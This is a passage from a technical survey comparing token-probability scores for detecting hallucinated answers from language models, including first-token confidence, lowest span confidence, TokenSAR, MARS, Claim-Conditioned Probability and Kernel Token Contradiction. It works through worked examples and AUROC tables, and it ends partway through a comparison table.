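Gabriel and Wang gave three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, a set of factual questions. The models had to answer from memory, with instructions to use as few words as possible. Another model judged the answers. For comparison, the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question and measured how many meant the same as the original.

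| Average AUROC | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Agreement in meaning among sampled answers | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| Confidence stated by the model as a number | 0.705 | 0.695 |

First-token confidence was significantly better than agreement among samples in three of the six model-dataset combinations and not significantly different in the other three. Gabriel and Wang therefore describe the two methods as matching. First-token confidence requires generating about one-eleventh as much text. Combining the two methods raised the AUROC by only 0.02 on average. Length had little to do with the result on PopQA, but on TriviaQA a small correlation with length remained for two models after the researchers controlled for correctness.

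Gabriel and Wang did not test sequence probability or any other score computed from the same single answer, so their study doesn't show that the first token is better for detecting hallucinations than the whole answer. In an answer of one or two tokens, all these scores would draw on much the same information. Gabriel and Wang also tried only one number of candidates, 100, so it is unclear how well the method would work with 20, the most that OpenAI's interface returns.

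The score depends on finding the right token. The procedure skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", but it doesn't skip "The" or "It". In the invented example, it would give the false answer a confidence of 0.91 and the true one 0.70. Using the probabilities of the city names would reverse the order, with 0.72 for "Sydney" and 0.96 for "Canberra", but a detector would first have to identify which token names the city.

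Even in a short answer, the uncertainty can come after the first token. If the answer is a year and the first token is "19", that token may have a high probability while the remaining digits have low ones. Gabriel and Wang also state that the score won't reliably catch false statements to which the model gives a high probability, and that their results may not apply to long answers or to answers based on retrieved documents.

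### Looking for the weakest pair of words

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, propose a compromise between averaging token probabilities over the whole answer and using only the lowest one. Averaging can hide a short error in a long answer, while the least probable token may just be part of a rare but correct name or a word split in an unusual way. Their method slides a two-word window along the answer and keeps the lowest confidence.

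It first groups the tokens into words, leaving punctuation attached, and computes the mean probability q(k) of the tokens in each word k. The score is then

R = −ln min [q(k) + q(k+1)] / 2

where the minimum runs over all pairs of neighboring words. A higher R means a greater risk of error, and the pair that produced it shows a reader where to look.

The false Sydney answer still looks safer than the Canberra answer, because its weakest pair, "is Sydney", has a mean of 0.715, while the weakest pair in the Canberra answer, "It is", has a mean of 0.625. The next weakest pair in the Canberra answer is "Canberra, of", at 0.63, because the comma lowers the average for "Canberra".

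Qiao and colleagues tested the score on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. When they judged answers by their similarity in meaning to a reference answer, the score's AUROC across the 16 combinations was on average 0.18 higher than that of perplexity and 0.05 higher than that of the lowest token probability. A window of two whole words had an average AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for a window of two tokens.

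About 60 percent of the total gain over perplexity comes from the results for Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 on CoQA and SQuAD, another set of questions about supplied passages. In these four combinations, perplexity had an AUROC between 0.30 and 0.39, which is worse than guessing. Answer length may partly explain these low scores, since full-sentence answers tend to have low perplexity and can be marked wrong for not resembling a reference answer of a few words.

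The choice of average also matters. On long answers from RAGTruth, the collection with human-marked errors, the score reached an AUROC of 0.59 with the ordinary mean of the two words. With a geometric or harmonic mean, which lets one very low value dominate, it fell below 0.39. The ordinary mean worked better because a single improbable word affects it less, but this also makes it less sensitive to false names and dates, which are often single words.

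Under this formula, a pair's mean cannot fall below 0.5 if one of its words has a probability of 1, however improbable the other word is. Two harmless words with a probability of 0.45 each would look riskier. Averaging within words has a similar effect. It would give the three-token surname from the earlier example a confidence of 0.71, although its probability was 0.19.

### Choosing a score for short, long and mixed answers

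Results from Qiao and colleagues for Llama 2 models show how much the choice of score depends on the type of answer. The last two rows are closest to a chatbot's long answers.

| AUROC | Perplexity | Lowest token probability | Lowest span confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short answers from memory | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
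| CoQA, answers about a passage | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| RAGTruth, long answers based on sources | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| FELM, open-ended answers | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The choice of score matters least when answers are only a few words long. All three scores worked about equally well on TriviaQA with this model, though on Natural Questions, another set of short factual questions, Gemma 2 had an AUROC of 0.56 with perplexity and 0.79 with lowest span confidence. Sequence probability is a sensible default for short greedy answers because it has the clearest theoretical justification and the answers differ little in length. First-token confidence is an alternative if the prompt makes the model begin with the answer. Changing the prompt can improve either score more than a better formula can, because a reply of just "Canberra" leaves out the opening words and punctuation that made the true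 answer look uncertain.

Long answers are harder for every score in the table. Sequence probability mostly reflects their length, and perplexity can change little when a single error is averaged with hundreds of easy tokens. The lowest token probability also depends on length, even though length isn't in its formula. If each token has a 1 percent chance of falling below 0.10, the chance that at least one does is 6 percent for a six-token answer and 87 percent for a 200-token answer. A threshold of 0.10 would therefore flag most long answers, which may be why this score did so badly on RAGTruth and FELM.

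Lowest span confidence was the best of these scores on RAGTruth, but its AUROC was 0.59, so it ranked a faithful answer as riskier than a hallucinated one in about four out of ten pairs. Entropy is worth trying where an interface returns the other candidate tokens. On FELM, mean token entropy and another score that uses the full distribution averaged between 0.63 and 0.65 across three models, compared with 0.60 for lowest span confidence. These are proxy scores, however, because other systems wrote the answers.

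A service whose answers range from one word to several paragraphs can't use one threshold on sequence probability. Perplexity makes the scores more comparable but leaves a bias toward long answers, which UNCERTAINTY-LINE can reduce. A developer could also split each answer into sentences and score each one separately. This makes the scored passages more similar in length and keeps an error from being averaged out across the whole answer.

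Mixing tasks is also a problem, because the relation between length and quality varies by task. Longer math solutions were more often wrong, while longer news summaries were slightly better. A single correction fitted to both would push some scores in the wrong direction, so a developer would need to fit a separate correction for each kind of task.

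## Why these scores miss the meaning of the text

Every score computed from one answer's token probabilities measures how predictable the wording was, so it can rank a false answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital above a true one naming Canberra. Paraphrases, filler words and choices about what to mention can make a true answer look doubtful. A false name can also make the rest of a false passage more predictable. A detector that receives only numbers can't distinguish alternatives that contradict a word from those that agree with it.

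### Paraphrases divide the probability

Most classifiers choose between outputs that exclude one another, so a picture sorted under "cat" is not also sorted under "dog". Sentences don't work this way. Many of them mean the same thing, and a language model has to divide its probability among them. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect with two sets of possible answers to a question about the capital of France:

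| First case | Probability | Second case | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | Paris | 0.5 |
| Rome | 0.4 | It's Paris | 0.4 |
| London | 0.1 | London | 0.1 |
| **Entropy over answers** | 0.94 | **Entropy over answers** | 0.94 |
| **Entropy over meanings** | 0.94 | **Entropy over meanings** | 0.33 |

Predictive entropy is the entropy over a model's whole answers, and it ignores what those answers mean. If a model asked for the capital of France gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, its predictive entropy is 0.94 whatever the answers are. The model is wrong half the time if the answers are "Paris" (0.5) and two other cities, but only one time in ten if they are "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and another city. Adding the probabilities of "Paris" and "It's Paris" in the second case gives 0.9, which lowers the entropy to 0.33. Semantic entropy, a method that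 Kuhn and colleagues propose, similarly merges sampled answers that have the same meaning.

A score that uses a single answer has the same problem. The sequence probability of "Paris" is 0.5 in both cases, although the model in the second case assigns a probability of 0.9 to that meaning.

Holtzman, West and colleagues named the effect in *Surface Form Competition* (2021), after finding it in GPT-2 and GPT-3. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and took the option with the highest probability as the model's choice. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model is much more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't on the list but takes probability away from "whirlpool bath". In another example, which asks for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher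 probability than "Canada", but it gives "Canada" the higher probability if the other option reads "U.S. of A."

Even a trivial change of wording can greatly change a text's probability. When GPT-3 scored explanations for why a bar closed, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the second roughly 55 times less likely. Holtzman and colleagues then reversed the order and scored the statement that the bar closed after each explanation. Its log-probability was about −12 both times, because the scored words were now the same.

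They applied this reversal to COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. They concluded that competition between wordings was the main reason plain probability did worse than their corrected score, which divides an option's probability by its probability after a generic prompt. The accuracy figures support this conclusion less clearly than the researchers suggest. Reversing the questions helped plain probability in four of the eight models, made no difference in one and hurt it in three. In the largest model, plain probability's accuracy fell from 85.2 to 83.6 percent, while the corrected score reached 89.2 percent on the original questions. The reversed sentences were probably less natural, so the test doesn't establish how much of the gap came from competing wordings.

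Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out a limit on the effect. If the listed options have a total probability of M, other wordings of them can hold at most 1 − M. These other wordings cannot change the model's choice if

1 − M < p(first) − p(second)

where p(first) and p(second) are the probabilities of the two most probable options. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Only 0.10 remains for everything else, and even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach just 0.45.

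Wiegreffe and colleagues then tested models trained to follow instructions, using prompts that listed the options and included two solved examples. On each of three datasets, competition could have affected no more than 5 percent of the predictions. But putting more probability on the listed options did not always make a model more accurate, and it made some models considerably less accurate.

A prompt that fixes the form of the answer can therefore remove most of the problem. But a chatbot that answers freely isn't limited to a list of wordings, and longer answers have more possible paraphrases.

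Software also has trouble recognizing paraphrases. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested natural language inference (NLI) models, which judge whether one text implies another. They used 1,000 pairs of correct answers, one much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. A general-purpose model for comparing sentences made the opposite mistake, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer was correct and the other had its key fact changed.

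### Words that carry little meaning

In the Canberra answer, nearly all the negative log-probability came from "It", a comma and "of". Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, measured how much uncertainty such tokens contribute in real answers. They had OPT-13B, an open model from 2022, write ten answers to each question in CoQA, the set of questions about supplied passages. For every token they computed two quantities:

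relevance = 1 − similarity(answer, answer without the token)

share of uncertainty = −ln p(t) / Σ −ln p(i)

A separate model compared the answer with and without each token, with the question included in both texts, and rated their similarity from 0 to 1. A token whose deletion hardly changes the meaning therefore has a relevance near 0. A token's share of the uncertainty is its part of the answer's total negative log-probability. Duan and colleagues sorted the tokens into ten groups by relevance and added up the shares in each group.

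Most tokens had low relevance, and together they contributed far more uncertainty than the relevant ones. In one of the paper's examples, the question was about the ratio of an object's mass to its volume, and a model answered "density of an object". The word "density" carries the meaning, but "of" had extremely high uncertainty.

The groups with low relevance contain many more tokens, which raises their totals. Duan and colleagues used sums because averages could hide the combined effect of so many tokens. The result shows that unimportant tokens dominate a score that adds up uncertainty over the whole answer, but a typical filler word may be no more uncertain than a typical name.

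Deleting one token at a time can also make an important word look irrelevant. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography that mentions the town of Santa Cruz more than once. Removing just "Santa" or just "Cruz" barely changes the measured meaning, although the name is a fact a reader would want to check.

In tests by Duan and colleagues, giving filler words less weight barely improved detection over a plain total of the tokens' negative log-probabilities, which suggests that filler words are not the main obstacle. Their score, TokenSAR, weights each token's negative log-probability by its relevance. Across four chat models and two sets of questions, its AUROC averaged 0.678, compared with 0.675 for the unweighted total and 0.644 for the length-normalized version. The length-normalized score is the closer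 comparison, because TokenSAR's weights add up to 1, which makes it a kind of average too. The weighting made up for what was lost by dividing by length, but it added almost nothing beyond that.

These scores may miss the meaning of the text partly because informative words are often hard to predict even when they are correct. In a biography, for example, a model can give the correct birthplace or film title only a modest probability. Yeh and colleagues found that uncertainty scores frequently flag accurate names.

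Formatting has the opposite effect from filler words. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined five recent reasoning models' answers to mathematics and science questions. In every model and by all four measures of certainty, punctuation and formatting, mathematical symbols, and digits had higher average certainty than tokens containing ordinary words. An answer with more formatting can therefore look more certain on average than a plain one with the same content. This is compatible with Duan and colleagues' result, because a filler word such as "of" counts as an ordinary word here.

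### What to mention, how to word it and what is true

Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that a single token distribution can contain. A model may be uncertain about which claim to make next, about how to word it, or about the fact itself. They argue that only uncertainty about the fact matters for checking an answer.

Suppose a model writing a biography has reached the words "She graduated in", and gives "painting" a probability of 0.50, "1985" 0.30, "art" 0.10 and "sculpture" 0.10. The token entropy is 1.17. If "art" is just another way to say "painting", the entropy divides exactly into three parts:

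| Choice | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A year or a subject | entropy of 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Painting or sculpture | 0.70 × entropy of 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.29 |
| The word "painting" or the word "art" | 0.60 × entropy of 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.27 |

About a quarter of the total token entropy of 1.17 comes from the choice between painting and sculpture, the only choice that concerns a fact that could be wrong. The biography could give the year first, or leave it out, and still be true. A detector that computes token entropy gets only the total, so it can't tell how much comes from uncertainty about the fact.

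Log-probability also mixes uncertainty about the subject with uncertainty about wording. The token "painting" has a probability of 0.50, which suggests that the model is unsure of the subject. But if the model names a subject at all, the probability that the subject is painting, under either name, is 0.60/0.70, or 86 percent.

Fadeeva and colleagues propose Claim-Conditioned Probability, a score designed to keep only the uncertainty about the fact. In a generated biography of Madonna, their score flags a wrong number of awards, while the product of the token probabilities flags a correct claim. This is a single chosen example, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

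The boundaries between the three kinds of uncertainty are also less clear than the definitions suggest. Fadeeva and colleagues count a broader term, such as "art" for "painting", as a difference in wording. But a model that hasn't learned whether someone studied painting or sculpture can write "art" and be right either way, so a high probability for the broader word may reflect uncertainty about the fact. Similarly, uncertainty about what to mention can be informative, because a model may be more likely to move on to the year if it has learned little about the subject. Removing both kinds of uncertainty could therefore also remove some evidence of error.

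### A false beginning makes the rest look certain

A model computes each token's probability from the text before it, including any mistakes. Suppose a physicist studied in Manchester, but a model writes that she studied at Cambridge and adds that she belonged to Trinity College. "Trinity" may have a high probability because it is a well-known Cambridge college. Its log-probability reflects how well it fits with "Cambridge", even though "Cambridge" is wrong.

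Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured this on the passages marked as unsupported in RAGTruth. They recomputed the logits for answers from four open models released in 2023. Each model's answers contained between 1,395 and 1,953 marked passages. They compared the tokens at each position within these passages with the tokens outside them.

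The first token of a marked passage was fairly easy to detect, with an AUROC close to 0.8 for entropy and perplexity in all four models. For later tokens, every score tested had an AUROC only slightly above 0.5.

Most of the tokens in a hallucination are later ones, because the median passage was six to eight tokens long. If a passage has seven tokens, with an AUROC of 0.80 for the first and 0.52 for each of the rest, the AUROC for all seven together is

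(0.80 + 6 × 0.52) / 7 = 0.56

A detector that treats all tokens alike therefore loses most of the signal from the first one.

The figure of 0.8 probably overstates how well the first token of a phrase indicates that the phrase is false. The comparison was with all the tokens outside the marked passages, many of which were easy continuations of words and phrases, but true names and phrases also tend to begin with a token that is hard to predict. In the answers that Zhou and colleagues studied, the later pieces of a word had higher average certainty than its first piece in all five models. Comparing the first tokens of false phrases with only those of true phrases would show how much of the effect is due to hallucination. Snel and Oh also found that the first token was much easier to detect in some answers than in others.

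A similar pattern appears across whole sentences. Yeh and colleagues built a dataset called HalluEntity from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 short units, which they call entities although the units include words such as "he" and "on", and labelled 15 percent of them as hallucinated. The false content was concentrated toward the ends of sentences:

| Position in the sentence | Share hallucinated |
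|---|---|
| First six words | 9% |
| Middle | 25% |
| Last six words | 36% |

In the text that Yeh and colleagues scored, errors were rare at the start of sentences and common at the end. But the models they used for scoring gave the lowest probabilities to the first few words of a sentence, and the probabilities rose as it went on. Negative log-probability therefore raised more false alarms at the start of sentences and missed more errors at the end.

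Negative log-probability and token entropy, both computed with Llama 3 8B, each had an AUROC of 0.57. At the threshold that best balanced missed errors and false alarms, negative log-probability flagged 74 percent of the hallucinated units, but only 18 percent of the units it flagged were hallucinated, compared with 15 percent if units were flagged at random. Larger models rarely did much better.

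A score called Focus reached 0.78 on the same data. It passes uncertainty from earlier tokens to later ones, so a doubtful name also counts against the details that follow it. It also counts only names and other keywords and adjusts for how rare a word is, so the gain can't be credited to any one of these changes. Passing uncertainty along led to fewer missed errors late in a sentence, but more false alarms there. A gray-box detector can't use Focus, because the score relies on the model's attention weights to determine how much uncertainty to pass to each token.

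HalluEntity used probabilities from other models to score biographies written by ChatGPT. These proxies' probabilities are also conditioned on the false beginning of a sentence, so they should show the same growing certainty. But a proxy's uncertainty at the start doesn't show where ChatGPT was unsure, which is a weakness of all proxy scoring. ChatGPT's own probabilities might have done better than 0.57.

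### The same numbers can belong to different words

Sequence probability, perplexity and token entropy use the probabilities of the tokens but ignore what the tokens are. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem by comparing a model whose likely next words are "big" and "small" with one whose likely next words are "big" and "huge". Suppose both models write "big" and give it a probability of 0.6, with 0.4 for the other word. The entropy is 0.67 in both cases, even though "small" contradicts "big" and "huge" means nearly the same thing.

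Their argument applies to any detector that uses only the numbers:

1. At each position, the interface returns a list of candidate tokens with their probabilities, and the probability of the token the model wrote.
2. A numbers-only detector discards the tokens and keeps the probabilities in order.
3. Two answers can have different tokens and exactly the same probabilities at every position.
4. A detector with no random element gives the same output whenever it gets the same input.
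5. It must therefore give both answers the same score.

If two answers have identical token probabilities, a detector that receives only those probabilities has to flag both or neither. When one answer is true and the other is false, it therefore gets one of them wrong at any threshold. This applies to a simple average and to a large neural network trained on millions of labelled answers. More training doesn't help, because the detector's input doesn't contain the difference between the two answers.

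The argument is valid, but its third premise describes a rare possibility, since two long answers will almost never have identical probabilities at every position. Real answers are more likely to have similar probabilities, which a detector could in principle tell apart. But the small differences between them may have nothing to do with whether the alternatives are synonyms, so the problem remains in a weaker form.

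Nor does the argument establish how much detection suffers. The missing tokens matter only if they help to predict errors once the probabilities are known. In symbols, they matter if

P(false | probabilities, tokens) ≠ P(false | probabilities)

for some answers. Suppose 100 answers have the same probabilities. In 50 of them the main alternatives are synonyms, and 10 percent of these answers are false. In the other 50 the alternatives conflict, and 40 percent are false. A numbers-only detector gives all 100 the same score, so its AUROC within this group is 0.50. A detector that could recognize which alternatives conflict would reach 0.70. But if 25 percent of the answers were false in both halves, this distinction would be worthless and the AUROC would be 0.50 either way.

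Goldshtein and colleagues trained a detector called GURI on the tokens as well as the numbers, and on average it did better than one trained on the numbers alone. The tokens therefore contain useful information, but GURI may not have learned to tell synonyms from contradictions. It represents each token with a fixed random vector, which contains no information about which words have similar meanings. Replacing these with vectors from a trained language model, which do, did not improve the results. GURI may instead have learned that certain words tend to appear among the candidates when a model is about to make a mistake.

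### Uncertainty about wording can still predict errors

Uncertainty about wording may sometimes help a detector instead of just adding noise. An unfamiliar question could make the wording of an answer less predictable, along with the choice and order of facts.

Zhou and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and calculated four measures of certainty, each averaged over the full text of an answer. Every measure was better at telling questions a model usually got right from those it usually got wrong than at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the measures were close to guessing at picking out the right answers to a question, but they still gave some indication of which questions were hard. A score can therefore help people decide which questions need checking even if it is little help in choosing between two answers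 to the same question.

The tests by Duan and colleagues also suggest that wording can carry useful information. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.653, lower than the 0.675 of predictive entropy, which counts every paraphrase as a different answer. But Kuhn and colleagues had found that semantic entropy did better than the entropy scores they compared it with on TriviaQA and CoQA.

The way Duan and colleagues graded answers may explain some of the difference. They marked an answer correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, so they could mark a long or unusually worded answer wrong even if it was true. Such answers also tend to have low probabilities, which would make a score sensitive to wording look better at finding factual errors than it is.

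## Building meaning back into the score for a single answer

A detector can partly account for meaning without sampling more answers. It can give more weight to the words that answer the question, check whether the likely alternatives to a word contradict it, or ask the model whether its answer is true. These methods often do better than scores that ignore meaning, but the gain over the best simple score is usually small. Some of the methods also rely on extra models, which make their own mistakes.

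### Giving the important words more weight

TokenSAR, the weighted score from Duan and colleagues, uses the relevance values that they measured by deleting one token at a time. It divides each token's relevance r(t) by R, the total relevance of all tokens in the answer, so that the weights add up to 1. It then takes a weighted average of the negative log-probabilities:

TokenSAR = Σ (r(t) / R) × (−ln p(t))

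A higher value means more uncertainty. If all tokens were equally relevant, TokenSAR would equal the ordinary average.

Weights like these can correct the ranking of the two invented answers about Australia's capital. Suppose the city name has a weight of 0.8 and each of the other five tokens has 0.04:

| | City name | Other five tokens | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer (Sydney) | 0.8 × 0.799 = 0.639 | 0.04 × 0.166 = 0.007 | 0.65 |
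| True answer (Canberra) | 0.8 × 0.030 = 0.024 | 0.04 × 2.826 = 0.113 | 0.14 |

The unweighted averages were 0.16 for the false answer and 0.48 for the true one, so the weights correct the ranking. This works only if the city name gets more than about 41 percent of the total weight, and a similarity model may not give it that much.

*MARS* gives an example in which TokenSAR puts too little weight on the answer itself. Asked for the world's tallest building, a model names the Burj Khalifa in a long sentence that ends with praise for modern engineering and architecture. The six tokens of "The Burj Khalifa" get 15 percent of TokenSAR's total weight, while "modern engineering and architecture" gets 19 percent. The name gets little weight because the similarity model compares two long sentences that differ only by a fragment of it, and so finds little change in meaning.

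The method that the paper proposes, also called MARS, deletes whole phrases instead of single tokens. It also uses a different kind of model to measure the effect, one trained to judge whether an answer to a question matches a reference answer. The original answer serves as the reference, and a phrase is important if the answer no longer matches without it. MARS shares each phrase's importance equally among its tokens and computes

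MARS = Π p(t)^w(t), with w(t) = 1/(2L) + u(t)/2

Here L is the number of tokens, and u(t) is the importance of token t. The importance values add up to 1, and in the Burj Khalifa example, the building's name gets 84 percent of the total. A higher MARS score means more confidence.

MARS spreads half of each answer's total weight evenly across the tokens, as in length normalization, and distributes the other half by importance. This limits the harm from bad importance values, but it also limits the benefit of good ones. With an importance of 0.8 for the city name and 0.04 for each other token, the negative logarithm of the MARS score is 0.40 for the Sydney answer and 0.31 for the Canberra answer. The ranking is still right, but the gap is much smaller than TokenSAR's, and the city name now needs an importance of at least 0.65 for the ranking to be right.

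MARS also needs less computation than TokenSAR, which runs a similarity model with about 355 million parameters once for every token. MARS uses a model with 110 million parameters, trained to find the phrases and estimate their importance in a single run. This adds about 1.5 percent to the computation and memory that a 7-billion-parameter model needs.

They tested MARS on five open models from 2023 with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and on a smaller set of medical questions with one medical model. The table gives average AUROCs:

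| | Length-normalized probability | MARS |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.748 |
| Natural Questions | 0.673 | 0.696 |
| WebQA | 0.647 | 0.660 |
| Medical questions | 0.624 | 0.629 |

The importance model learned from questions in the training sets of TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The smaller gains on the other two datasets may therefore better indicate how MARS would do on unfamiliar questions. The medical answers also tended to need several sentences of explanation, which makes them harder to score.

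In a comparison on two of the models, about half of the gain on TriviaQA came from treating phrases as units. Giving a phrase's whole weight to its least certain token worked about as well as sharing the weight equally among its tokens, but giving it to the most certain token removed the gain, because that token is often a predictable later piece of a name.

The evidence for TokenSAR is weaker than its main result suggests. Duan and colleagues emphasize that on chat models from 2023, its average AUROC was 0.025 higher than that of semantic entropy. But it was only 0.003 higher than that of the plain total of negative log-probabilities, which needs no similarity model. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, TokenSAR beat the total in five, matched it in two and did worse in one, and its largest gain was 0.010. The paper's bigger improvements come from SentSAR, a companion method that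 compares several sampled answers.

Duan and colleagues also report results for an older group of models, graded by a looser standard of correctness. The length-normalized score did much better than the plain total (0.712 against 0.643), and TokenSAR again scored just above the better of the two, at 0.715. TokenSAR may therefore be useful when it's unclear whether to normalize by length. Both sets of tests used several sampled answers per question, so they don't directly show how well TokenSAR works on one answer.

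Changing the similarity model can make more difference than switching from the plain total to TokenSAR. When Duan and colleagues tried other similarity models in a method that combines TokenSAR with SentSAR, its AUROC changed by up to 0.02. MARS was compared with the length-normalized score but not with the plain total or the lowest token probability, so a simpler score might have achieved part of its gain.

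### Comparing a word with its alternatives

Reweighting doesn't reveal whether the model was choosing between synonyms or between conflicting facts. Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP), from Fadeeva and colleagues, looks at the candidate tokens to find out. It works in five steps:

1. Split the answer into short factual claims and find the words that express each one.
2. For each of these words, take the K most probable alternatives at that position.
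3. Put each alternative in place of the original word, and use an NLI model to compare the new text with the original.
4. Keep the alternatives that entail or contradict the original, and drop the neutral ones, which Fadeeva and colleagues treat as the start of a different kind of claim.
5. Divide the probability of the entailing words by the probability of all the words that remain:

CCP(word) = entailing / (entailing + contradicting)

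The original word counts as entailing itself. The confidence in a claim is the product of the values for its words.

In the Sydney answer, the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.45, and three other tokens shared the rest equally. Suppose they were these:

| Candidate | Probability | NLI label |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.450 | entails |
| Canberra | 0.183 | contradicts |
| Melbourne | 0.183 | contradicts |
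| located | 0.183 | neutral |

CCP excludes the word "located" from the calculation because it would begin a statement about where the capital is. The value for "Sydney" is 0.450 / (0.450 + 0.183 + 0.183), or 0.55. "Canberra" in the true answer has a value of at least 0.97, because its alternatives have a total probability of 0.03. CCP ignores the comma and "of course", which aren't part of the claim, and gives function words such as "It" a value of 1. CCP therefore ranks the true answer as more certain.

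A single wrong label can change the result a lot. If the NLI model labeled "Canberra" neutral, the value for the false answer, "Sydney", would rise from 0.55 to 0.71, making it look more certain. If the model labeled "Canberra" as entailing "Sydney", the value would rise to 0.78.

The amount of text the NLI model compares affects how often it makes such mistakes. On biographies by Vicuna 13B, an open model from 2023, CCP had an AUROC of 0.66 when the NLI model received the claim's own words up to the one in question, 0.64 when it received that word alone, and 0.59 when it received the whole sentence up to that word. Fadeeva and colleagues found that the longest text led the NLI model to label too many alternatives as entailing, probably because the two versions were almost identical.

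Their main experiment used biographies of 100 famous people in each of four languages, written by seven models. GPT-4 split the biographies into claims. For English, a fact-checking program called FactScore compared the claims with Wikipedia, while for the other languages people checked them by hand. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of model and language:

| Model and language | CCP | Product of token probabilities | Maximum token entropy |
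|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 13B, English | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Jais 13B, English | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, English | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Yi 6B, Chinese | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

CCP came first in every row, though its leads on the two OpenAI models are within the reported margins of error. The OpenAI interface returned only five alternatives at the time, while the other models provided ten. In a separate test, using five instead of ten lowered CCP's AUROC by 0.02, and using more than eight brought no further gain. The 20 alternatives that OpenAI now returns for some models would therefore be enough.

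A higher AUROC doesn't mean that most flagged claims are false. For Mistral, CCP's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.34, while guessing would have scored about 0.29, the share of claims that FactScore marked as unsupported. CCP beat guessing by much more on Jais in English, with 0.33 against 0.16.

FactScore's labels are also unreliable, agreeing with human judgment on only 77 of 100 English claims. On the same claims, CCP reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for FactScore, even though FactScore had access to Wikipedia. But the sample is small, and FactScore gave only yes-or-no labels, which puts it at a disadvantage because AUROC measures ranking.

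CCP added 8 percent to the time it took to generate and score the biographies, or 3 percent with a much smaller NLI model that worked about as well. These figures leave out the time GPT-4 took to split the text into claims and match them to words, so a working system would be slower.

CCP also has a problem with long answers. It multiplies the values of all the words, so a thousand words at 0.999 each give a total confidence of just 0.37. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) applied CCP to entire scientific answers, which averaged 286 to 2,403 tokens depending on the dataset. The resulting confidence values poorly matched how often the answers were right. CCP is better suited to the short claims for which Fadeeva and colleagues designed it.

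### Detecting contradictions without an NLI model

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) reported that CCP takes much longer than the earlier figures suggest. On a graphics processor, it added 40 to 163 percent to the time the language model took to write the answer. Differences in hardware and in how the two teams grouped their calculations may explain the gap, so anyone planning to use CCP should time it on their own system.

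Their alternative, Kernel Token Contradiction (KTC), replaces the NLI model with word statistics from Wikipedia. The idea is that two tokens probably contradict each other if they appear next to the same words. For example, "699" and "499" can fill the same place in a price, but only one can be right. KTC looks up the few tokens that most often appear immediately before or after each candidate, and gives each pair of candidates a compatibility score:

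compatibility = 1 − (shared neighbors / neighbors per token)

If two tokens share three of their four most frequent neighbors, their compatibility is 0.25. Their compatibility is 1 if one token is the beginning of the other, since the model could write the rest next.

KTC then combines the compatibility scores with the candidates' probabilities in a matrix:

M = P^½ exp(−τL) P^½, divided by its trace

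P is a diagonal matrix of the candidates' probabilities. L has the negative compatibility scores off its diagonal, and diagonal values that make each row add up to zero. The setting τ, usually 0.2 or 0.3, controls how much compatibility reduces the uncertainty. The final score is the von Neumann entropy of M, which applies the usual entropy formula to the eigenvalues of the matrix:

KTC = −Σ λ ln λ

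KTC equals the ordinary token entropy if all the candidates conflict and is close to zero if they are all compatible. Suppose two of 24 candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the others have almost no probability. The token entropy is 0.67. With τ at 0.3, KTC is also 0.67 if all 24 conflict, but about 0.05 if they are all compatible.

Dentan and colleagues compared the methods on 698 hand-labelled answers, which contained 9,359 claims, and on 4,673 answers with automatic labels. The answers came from 16 models and were in English, French, German and Spanish. The precision columns cover only the claims that a detector ranks as most suspicious, up to the point where it has found a fifth of the false ones. Each figure is the best that a method achieved with any of its reported settings:

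| | AUROC, human labels | Precision, human labels | AUROC, automatic labels | Precision, automatic labels | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 40–163% (GPU) |
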